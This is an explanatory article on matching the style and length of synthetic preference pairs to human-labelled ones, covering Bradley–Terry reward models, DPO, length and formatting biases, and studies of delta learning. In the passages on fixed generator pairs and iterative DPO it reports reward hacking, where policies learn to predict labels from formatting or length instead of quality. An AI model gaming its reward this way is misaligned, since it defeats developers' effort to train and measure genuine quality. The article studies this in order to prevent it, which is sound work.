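# Matching the Style and Length of Human Preference Pairs in Synthetic Preference Data

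## What preference pairs are and where their style comes from

Developers usually train a language model first to continue text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to produce the kind of answer people prefer. The last stage uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score a response to a prompt with a single number. They then use these scores to train the language model, which is called the policy in this role, or to pick the best of several outputs.

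Human labels are slow and costly to collect, so machines now produce a large share of preference data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says the company relied on about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them preference data, while its generation pipeline produced over 98% of the data for fine-tuning. A synthetic pair is one whose label comes from a machine procedure, and in most cases a machine wrote both responses too. The label can be correct even if the pair looks quite unlike those that people labelled. For instance, the chosen response may be twice as long as the rejected one, while the two responses in human-labelled pairs are nearly equal in length. The goal of avoiding this mismatch got its name in July 2024, when *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generating synthetic pairs, listed "mimicing the style of ground-truth preference pairs" among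 the benefits of its method.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the probability comes to depend only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x,

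P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Adding 5, or any other constant, to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the constant has to be set separately. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set it by shifting their scores so that a set of reference summaries averaged zero.

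Because only the difference counts, a trait that both responses share to the same degree mostly cancels out. The formula does not distinguish differences in quality from differences in length or tone.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the same chosen and rejected responses with a loss of the same form but needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the scaled logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model, so each pair adjusts the policy directly.

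### Who wrote the "ground truth"

In most human-labelled preference sets, people supply the labels, although the phrase "ground truth" may suggest that they also wrote the text. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) observes that people typically give feedback on model outputs, and cost is one reason. For the question-answering data in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a worker needed about six minutes per question to mark errors and state preferences, compared with about fifteen minutes to write an answer from scratch.

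TL;DR summarization, the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, combines human writing and model output. Its prompts are Reddit posts, many of which end with the poster's own short summary, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). To limit the effect of length, the OpenAI researchers kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 123,169 posts. They trained models of 750 million to 6.7 billion parameters on these summaries and sampled new ones. They then paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries, and released 64,832 of these comparisons.

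In Stiennon and colleagues' breakdown of the labels behind their final reward models, 28,242 of 64,709 comparisons (44%) include the Reddit author's own summary, and the rest compare two model-written summaries. Just over half of all the comparisons involve only summaries by the Reddit authors and the two earliest models, which had 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues did not plan this mixture; they report that they sampled from whichever models seemed best at the time. Matching TL;DR therefore mostly means matching small models from 2020 that had learned to write like Reddit users under a length cap.

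The labellers chose between summaries, and their instructions shaped that choice. A good summary was supposed to capture the essence of the post, be clear and accurate, serve the post's purpose, be concise, and keep the style of the original. Qualities earlier in that list carried more weight, so style counted the least.

In QA Feedback, the dataset of Wu and colleagues, every response comes from the same fine-tuned model, so the two responses in a pair differ only because of sampling. Each prompt is an ambiguous factual question with passages that contain the answer. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by present standards, on 1,000 examples with human-written answers of roughly 65 words. They then sampled four answers from it for each of the 2,853 remaining training questions, which gives six pairs per question and 17,118 pairs in total. Workers chose the answer in each pair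 with fewer or less serious errors, or declared a tie.

In both datasets, then, the style to be matched is largely that of an older model. Labellers chose between two finished responses and did not edit them. The typical length and phrasing of a response therefore come from the model that wrote it, and human taste shows up only in how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

One exception is the dataset of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), in which an expert wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91.0%) and a range of models wrote the rejected responses. Comparing accepted with rejected responses in this dataset is very nearly the same as comparing human with machine prose, so any feature that distinguishes the two will also predict the label.

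### UltraFeedback as "real" data

UltraFeedback has no human labels. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family in the pool so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

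Researchers have nonetheless used these scores as the standard for judging synthetic data. Shen and colleagues pair the best- and worst-scored responses to each prompt when the scores differ by at least 1.5, and classify the pairs as "real" data, which they describe as human rated. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) trains what it calls a ground-truth preference model partly on UltraFeedback, so "ground truth" here means little more than data the experimenters chose to take as given.

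How much this matters depends on how closely GPT-4's judgments match people's. On 400 comparisons, about a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time. Chance agreement was 33%, since ties counted as a third option. The annotators agreed with one another only 55 to 58% of the time, so by this test GPT-4 was about as good a judge as any one of them. But we can't tell from these rates where GPT-4 and people disagree. If they disagree mostly when one response is longer or better formatted, a synthetic set that matches UltraFeedback will also copy that difference from human preferences. Cui and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can be biased towards certain lengths and styles.

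### What counts as style

Style here means the features of a response, such as length, formatting, wording and tone, that can vary while the content stays the same. Some features fit this definition clearly. For example, a writer can turn a list into a paragraph, or change "I am concerned" to "I'm worried", without losing information.

Length is harder to classify as style or content. A longer summary usually covers more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues treat the right balance between brevity and coverage as part of the task. They told their labellers to reward concision, so a preference for the shorter of two summaries could be a correct judgment of quality. It seems best to treat length as a style feature that is often entangled with content, and to be suspicious of any analysis that attributes its effect entirely to style or entirely to content.

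The normal length of a response also depends on the reference set, the pairs that the synthetic ones are compared with. Cui and colleagues counted an average of 36.6 tokens per response in the TL;DR data, 107.9 in QA Feedback and 305.3 in UltraFeedback. The three share no general human-preferred style that a generator could aim for.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A claim that synthetic data "matches in style" can refer to any of three comparisons, and a dataset can pass one while failing another.

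Comparing the chosen and rejected responses within each pair requires only one dataset. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average 956 characters, only 16 more than rejected ones. *VaPR* (2025) makes the same comparison on synthetic pairs for models that handle both images and text. Its rejected responses are targeted edits of the chosen ones, and the two stay close in length and wording even when they are long. This result describes the synthetic pairs and does not show that human-labelled pairs are similarly close.

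One can also ignore the pairing and the labels, and compare synthetic responses with those in the reference set on measures such as average length, the share of responses with bullet points, and typical vocabulary. If these differ, the reward model trains on text unlike the text it will later score.

The remaining comparison is between the chosen–rejected difference in one dataset and the chosen–rejected difference in the other. For length, this difference can be measured by the length ratio, which is the length of the chosen response divided by that of the rejected one. Shen and colleagues compare the distribution of this ratio in synthetic pairs with its distribution in QA Feedback. Read literally, "the style of preference pairs" suggests this comparison.

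A synthetic set can match a reference set on one measure of length and differ on another. In an invented example, the chosen responses in the reference set average 110 tokens and the rejected ones 100. A synthetic set with averages of 220 and 200 has the same ratio, 1.1, but its responses are twice as long. A second set, with averages of 150 and 60, matches the reference set's overall average of 105 tokens, but its ratio is 2.5. A third, with averages of 105 and 105, also matches the overall average, but its chosen responses are no longer than its rejected ones on average, so it lacks the slight bias towards longer responses in the human labels.

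*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how changing the source of the labels can change a preference dataset even when the responses stay the same. Its responses were written to fixed levels of quality, and the response written to the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. If the labels follow these intended levels, length predicts the winner almost perfectly. But people who judged the same pairs agreed with the intended order only 66.9% of the time, so with human labels the longer response wins in only about two cases out of three. Checking responses individually could not detect this difference, because both versions of the dataset contain the same texts.

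The same distinction appears within a single prompt. For example, a Reddit user might write that the usual flea treatments no longer work on her dogs, that one tablet works but may have side effects, and that she wants to know what other owners use. The four summaries below are invented, in the style of TL;DR.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pair | Usual flea treatments have stopped working on my dogs. One tablet works but I'm worried about side effects. What do you use? (22 words) | Usual flea treatments have stopped working on my dogs. One tablet works and has no side effects. What do you use? (21 words) | 1.05 |
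| Synthetic pair | The usual flea treatments are no longer effective on my dogs. Although one tablet does work, I am concerned about its possible side effects. I would therefore be grateful to hear which products other owners use. (36 words) | Usual flea stuff quit working on my dogs. One tablet works, no side effects. What do you use? (18 words) | 2.00 |

Both chosen summaries give the same information, and both rejected ones contain the same error about side effects, so the labels are right in both rows. In the human-labelled pair, the error is almost the only difference between the two summaries. In the synthetic pair, the chosen summary is also twice as long and much more formal, so a reward model could learn to predict the label from length or formality without detecting the error.

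## How a difference in style misleads a reward model

How the difference in style arose determines whether a reward model trained on many pairs like the synthetic flea-treatment one ranks responses wrongly. If the synthetic set contains unfamiliar kinds of text but has labels that people would agree with, a flexible model with enough data can still learn the right ranking. But if the procedure that produced the data ties the label to style, the model learns a different ranking, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct it.

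### Different pairs or different labels

The probability of drawing a particular example from a preference dataset is the product of two factors:

P(prompt, a, b, and a wins) = P(prompt, a, b) × P(a wins | prompt, a, b).

The probability of an example in which a wins is P(prompt, a, b), the probability of the prompt and response pair, times P(a wins | prompt, a, b), the labelling rule, which gives the probability that a is chosen from that pair. A change in either term changes the re-weighting factor β, which is the example's probability under the synthetic data divided by its probability under the human-labelled data.

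Suppose that only the mix of pairs differs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The synthetic responses might be longer, for example, but people who saw the synthetic pairs would label them just as the procedure did. For any pair, the expected training loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency with which a wins. A model flexible enough to reach that minimum for every pair at once doesn't have to fit one pair worse to fit another better, so how common each pair is doesn't matter. With enough data, the model learns the same ranking from the synthetic set as it would from human-labelled pairs.

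The argument assumes that the synthetic set covers every kind of pair the reward model will later judge. If the chosen response is always both longer and more accurate, the set contains no pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate, so a preference for length fits the data as well as a preference for accuracy.

The model must also be able to represent the labelling rule. If it can't fit every pair, it will fit common pairs at the expense of rare ones, so what it learns depends on the mix of pairs. The Bradley–Terry form can itself prevent a fit. If people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores reproduces their choices, and the best-fitting scores depend on which of the three comparisons is most frequent.

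A less obvious assumption is that the reward model can detect whatever the labels depend on. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where it can't do so fully. In the simulation, preference depends on content and random noise, not on length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content, and a common cause makes content and length rise and fall together. Linear regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length helps predict the part of content that the noisy measure misses. A policy could therefore raise its score by about 0.53 per unit of length by padding its answers. Real reward models also judge accuracy imperfectly, so they may learn to rely on length even when every label is right. How much they rely on it will depend on how strongly length and accuracy are correlated in their training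 pairs.

Finally, the labelling rule has to stay the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explicitly assumes that the relation between the qualities that matter and the reward holds when the labeller or answer generator changes. Both usually change with synthetic data, so the assumption may fail.

The two ways of labelling *JudgmentBench* apply different rules to the same texts. Language models used as judges can change the rule too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry question to which GPT-4 preferred response B over response A. When the researchers added bold formatting to response A without changing its content, GPT-4 preferred A, so its rule did not depend only on content.

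People's choices are also associated with formatting, though perhaps less strongly. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of the responses that LMSYS Arena users preferred and in 4.5% of those they rejected. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The responses in the two collections came from different models, so the judge may not account for all of the difference between the collections. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored separate qualities such as truthfulness, the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%.

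Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove a style cue of this kind. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theory that explains why for DPO, when the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features. In that setting, the policy comes to rely on a style feature if chosen and rejected responses differ in it on average, or if differences in style are correlated with differences in quality. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample doesn't change them.

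This theory's claim about correlation doesn't contradict the result for covariate shift, because the two rest on different assumptions. If the labels followed quality in the Bradley–Terry form and the policy could represent that rule exactly, unlimited data would bring the weight on style to zero, as long as style and quality were not perfectly correlated. Reliance on style that comes from correlation alone therefore suggests that the policy can't represent the rule or can't measure quality well enough.

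### A bonus for length

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a reward model that can detect only which response is longer. It gives the longer response a bonus b and the shorter one a score of 0, so it predicts that the longer response wins with probability σ(b). If the longer response is the chosen one in a share q of the pairs, the average loss is

−q log σ(b) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(b)).

This is smallest when σ(b) = q, which gives b = ln(q / (1 − q)).

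If the chosen response is longer in 55% of human-labelled pairs, the longer response gets a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If it is longer in 82% of synthetic pairs, the bonus is ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. Suppose a short response beats a longer one by 1.0 on an accurate quality score. After the model adds the human-labelled bonus, the short response still leads by 0.80 and has a 69% chance of winning. With the synthetic bonus, it trails by 0.52 and has a 37% chance, so the model ranks the worse response first.

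Adding the bonus to a separate quality score is a simplification. A real reward model fits content and length together, and length gets weight only for the part of the labels that the model can't predict from content. The same 82% can therefore be harmless or harmful. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 820 of 1,000 synthetic pairs. If it is better in those 820 pairs and worse in the other 180, the labels follow quality, and a model that can measure quality can predict them without a length bonus.

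But suppose the longer response is better in only 550 of the 1,000 pairs. The procedure marks it as chosen in all of these, and also in 270 (60%) of the 450 pairs where the shorter response is better. For those 450 pairs, a perfect learner will predict a 60% chance that the longer response is chosen. Ten million pairs from the same procedure would only estimate that 60% more precisely. The length figures are identical in the two cases, so to tell them apart someone has to read pairs in which the shorter response looks better and check their labels.

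### Labels from model size

Some procedures assign the label without examining the responses. The best-known argument for doing so is the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* to explain why preference tuning on mediocre data can improve a model. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. According to the hypothesis, training on the comparison in some pairs can improve a model beyond the level of the chosen response, even when that response is no better than what the model can already write and imitating it would not help.

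The resulting recipe is cheap. Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and the 1.5B version write every rejected one. They always treated the larger model's response as better, and GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time when it relabelled the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data raised it to 63.0. Much stronger models wrote the responses in that data, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model as a judge and might reward style, but both trained models average 66.1 on the other ten.

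These results show that labels based on model size can carry a useful signal about quality. Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that the same mechanism works for pure style. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, and the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the three-heading responses gave an average of 4.4. A difference of one heading pushed the model far beyond anything in its training data because every pair favored the response with more headings.

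Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher over those of a weaker one. Let α be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and the ideal ones. The student improves if

(α_chosen − α_rejected)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × (overlap of errors).

The left side grows with the gap between the teachers. The overlap on the right measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is small for most pairs of teachers. This is less reassuring for real models from one family, because their habits of style aren't random directions and recur in every pair they write.

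### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ask how much such habits reveal about the label. They consider a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. A simple classifier guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both responses have it or both lack it. Suppose one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and uses the feature with probability p_c, while another writes all the rejected ones and uses it with probability p_r. The classifier's accuracy, once it guesses in the better of the two directions, is

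½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

For the proof, suppose p_c is larger than p_r and the two responses are independent. The classifier is right whenever only the chosen response has the feature, which happens with probability p_c(1 − p_r). It is right half the time when both or neither have it, which happens with probability p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r). Adding the first probability to half of the second gives ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the accuracy is 0.49 + ½(0.21 + 0.21) = 0.70.

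The formula holds even without the independence that Curci and colleagues assume. The accuracy always equals one half plus half the difference between the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and the probability that only the rejected one does. That difference is p_c − p_r whether or not the responses are independent. This matters because two responses to the same prompt often share features that the prompt calls for.

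The formula doesn't include the number of pairs. A fixed pair of generators gives every example the same expected gap, so the cue is as strong in a million pairs as in a thousand. The formula doesn't include quality either, so the classifier reaches 70% without any information about which response is better.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the gap. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are coding tasks. On maths, the larger model puts its final answer in a box 80% of the time and the smaller one 20% of the time, and on coding tasks these percentages are reversed. Each model then uses boxes in half of its responses, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50% for the whole dataset but 80% within each domain. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the responses, so it can learn to favour boxes in maths and penalize them in code.

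Drawing the two generators from a larger pool for each example replaces p_c − p_r with its average over all the examples. If a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in half the pairs and the rejected response in the other half, the average gap can fall to zero. Curci and colleagues prove that it does when selection depends only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If stronger models also tend to write longer answers, some gap remains however many models take part. A judge that favours length or formatting violates the condition that selection depends only on quality. The pool also has to vary within each domain, or gaps within domains can remain even when the overall average is zero.

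A flexible reward model may still find a cue even if the difference in bullet points averages zero. If it can recognize which models wrote a pair from their other habits, it can learn whether the preferred or rejected response tends to have more bullet points for that combination of models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found weak signs that finished reward models favour familiar models' styles, an effect that accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average.

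### Tests with fixed pairs and mixed generators

Curci and colleagues tested these predictions on the prompts of a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the original dataset, many models wrote the responses and a language model ranked them. In the new version, a fixed pair of models from one family responded to the same prompts, and the larger model's response counted as chosen. The researchers removed truncated responses and trained several models on each version, using a form of DPO whose loss divides by response length.

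They measured how often the chosen response was longer, and by how many characters. The last column below adds the bonus that a length-only reward model would learn from each dataset if ties are ignored.

| Data | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) | Implied length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture, labelled by a model | 55.25% | 64 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | 1.49 |
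| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 86.96% | 723 | 1.90 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.09 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.25 |

The Qwen and Gemma pairs have a strong length cue, and the OLMo pairs have almost none. To look for other cues, Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on responses to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The classifier used eleven formatting features, including bullet points, bold text and the markers around a final answer, but not length. They report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo pair. For another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can become, it was 100%, meaning that the classifier ranked every chosen response above every rejected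 one from formatting alone. The test covers only maths, where answer markers are especially distinctive, and other parts of the dataset may be harder to separate.

Training on fixed pairs gave poor benchmark results. The original data improved OLMo 2 1B by an average of 4.80 percentage points on four benchmarks, while five fixed pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with an average of −0.14. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all gained less from the Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B pair than from the original data, and three got worse.

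Length does not explain the pattern. The two Qwen pairs, in which the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, improved OLMo 2 1B slightly, while the two OLMo pairs with no bias towards longer responses made it worse. The loss had also already partly corrected for length. The weak results for the OLMo pairs led Curci and colleagues to examine formatting.

Curci and colleagues also found evidence in training. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit DPO reward is higher for the chosen response, was about 27 points higher on fixed-pair data than on the original data, although the benchmarks improved less. They interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy got better at predicting the labels using features unrelated to quality. This is plausible, but the two versions shared only their prompts, not their responses. A fixed pair might also have a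 wider or more consistent gap in quality than the original mixture, which would also make its labels easier to predict.

Changing the style of responses while keeping their content fixed would have tested the explanation directly, but the researchers considered this impractical for such a varied dataset and increased the number of generators instead. For the larger of two mixtures, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. No judge looked at individual responses. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

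| Trained model | Original data with judge | Average of five fixed pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

With nine generators, three of the four models improved more than with fixed pairs, closing 16% to 39% of the gap to the original data. Much of the gain came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On the other six benchmarks taken together, Qwen1.5-4B did worse than with fixed pairs. The mixture also added new generators, so its effect doesn't come from diversity alone. The mixture of seven is a cleaner comparison because it used only models from the fixed pairs. Its gains were smaller than those with nine generators for every model except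 Mistral-7B.

Neither mixture fully hid which model had written a response. In the mixture of nine models, three wrote only chosen responses and three wrote only rejected ones. In the mixture of seven, every model had a fixed role. A policy that learned to distinguish the models could still have predicted many labels, which might explain the modest improvement. The missing judge is another possible reason, since the original data differ from the fixed pairs in both their generators and their source of labels.

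The study has two further limits for someone matching human-labelled pairs. A model labelled its reference data, so the results don't measure distance from human preferences. The study also uses DPO throughout, so it shows how a policy responds to these cues but not whether a separate reward model would respond as strongly.

Despite these negative results, the same recipe has worked in other studies. Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B as generators, a pair that Curci and colleagues did not test. When Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairs from the Qwen 2.5 family, a wider quality gap helped up to a point, but two pairs that included the 72-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had success with a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. They preferred the output of a 7-billion-parameter model over that of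 a 3-billion-parameter model without checking any answers, and this worked about as well as training on a much stronger model's solutions sorted by correctness. Using stronger models to write the chosen responses made little difference in maths but steadily improved results in science and coding.

Lee and colleagues also found that benchmark gains are weak evidence of correct labels. They drew both responses from a single model and trained on all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised the maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that marked a wrong answer as better than a right one. These studies suggest that labels based on model size can work with some generators and fail with others. The studies don't yet let a builder predict which will happen from the style of the responses alone.

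### How few biased pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues varied style experimentally and trained separate reward models. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every example that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. For each format, they tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

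| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. So few were enough partly because the rest of the data contained no examples of the format to counteract them, and the format was the only thing that could explain the label in the added pairs. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses. The result is most relevant to a synthetic set that introduces a format the other data lack. Removing a format from the data doesn't guarantee that the reward model will be neutral about it, since the one trained without any bold text still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time.

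The researchers then used the biased reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew to 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The policy itself didn't change, but with more responses to choose from, the reward model picked formatted ones more often.

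Iterative DPO amplifies a reward model's style bias further because the policy learns from each round of selection. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on these pairs before it writes responses for the next batch. Zhang and colleagues compared three rounds of 20,000 prompts with a single round of DPO on all 60,000. Both started from a version of Llama 3 8B that used bold text in 0.37% of its responses and lists in 27.0%. The single round raised these shares to 4.2% and 44.8%, while iterative DPO raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar evidence that training with a reward model greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

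A standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Over the three rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Part of this rise may reflect better answers, but GPT-4 judges the benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 judge preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses in 80% of cases and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties.

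This outcome can occur without the injected pairs. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues evaluated a model that an earlier project had trained from the same starting point by iterative DPO, using a reward model based on a larger set of ordinary preference data. The earlier project's model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than the policy trained with the deliberately biased reward model.

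## Deciding what the synthetic pairs should resemble

The earlier project's model learned its heavy use of bold text from ordinary preference data, so resembling ordinary data doesn't guarantee a sound reward model. A builder has three options. The synthetic pairs can copy the human-labelled reference set, including its lengths and formats. They can be built so that length and formatting don't predict the label. Or they can resemble the responses the policy now writes, since the reward model will have to score those.

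Using the policy's own kind of response determines which texts appear in the pairs, while neutrality concerns how the labels relate to those texts, so a builder can aim for both. Copying the reference set determines both the texts and how the labels relate to them, so a faithful copy of an old reference set usually rules out the other two goals.

### Copying the reference set

The argument for copying the style and length of human pairs is that a reward model should predict what people choose, and a builder who corrects those choices replaces the labellers' judgment with their own. Some style preferences are reasonable. A cook wants numbered steps, and the TL;DR labellers had instructions to reward concision. But people also pick answers because they look thorough, and copying the labels preserves that habit too.

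In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred response was longer in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack infers preferences from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD is synthetic. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how its scores correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt.

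| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Synthetic procedure | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The human-labelled dataset has the weakest bias towards length, yet its reward model's scores follow length most closely. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs causes this. On most pairs, the reward model gave the two responses nearly equal scores throughout training. When it was confident, right or wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. Training a policy with this reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

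A synthetic set that reproduced the 55.7% exactly could well have had the same effect. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and a reward model that judges quality better should depend less on length. Even so, a small bias in the data doesn't guarantee a small bias in the reward model.

More recent votes also favour longer answers. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared two anonymous responses during their own conversations. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured richer formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but says an unmeasured difference could also explain the result. If people do make that association, their preference for slower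 responses is a habit that a reward model shouldn't learn. Evaluators in the 2025 study *Style Over Substance* showed a more harmful habit when they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AlpacaEval's designers originally left length and style uncontrolled in their automatic judge because people showed similar biases in the data the designers had analysed. A builder who copies the reference set relies on much the same reasoning. The designers had built the benchmark to guide the development of one model, and the biases became apparent when it became a public leaderboard. A reward model is more like the leaderboard, because training against it pushes a model towards whatever raises the score.

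### What Arena's style control separates

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its ordinary ranking gives each model a strength s and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds measured differences in style to the same formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄).

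The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values and then normalized. Before normalization, answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The regression estimates the strengths s and the style coefficients w together, so wins that a model's length or formatting predicts do not raise its s.

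| Style coefficient | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

With all four features in the formula, the coefficient for length is eight times the one for lists. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. Most of the apparent preference for lists disappears once length is in the formula, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

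The correction dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

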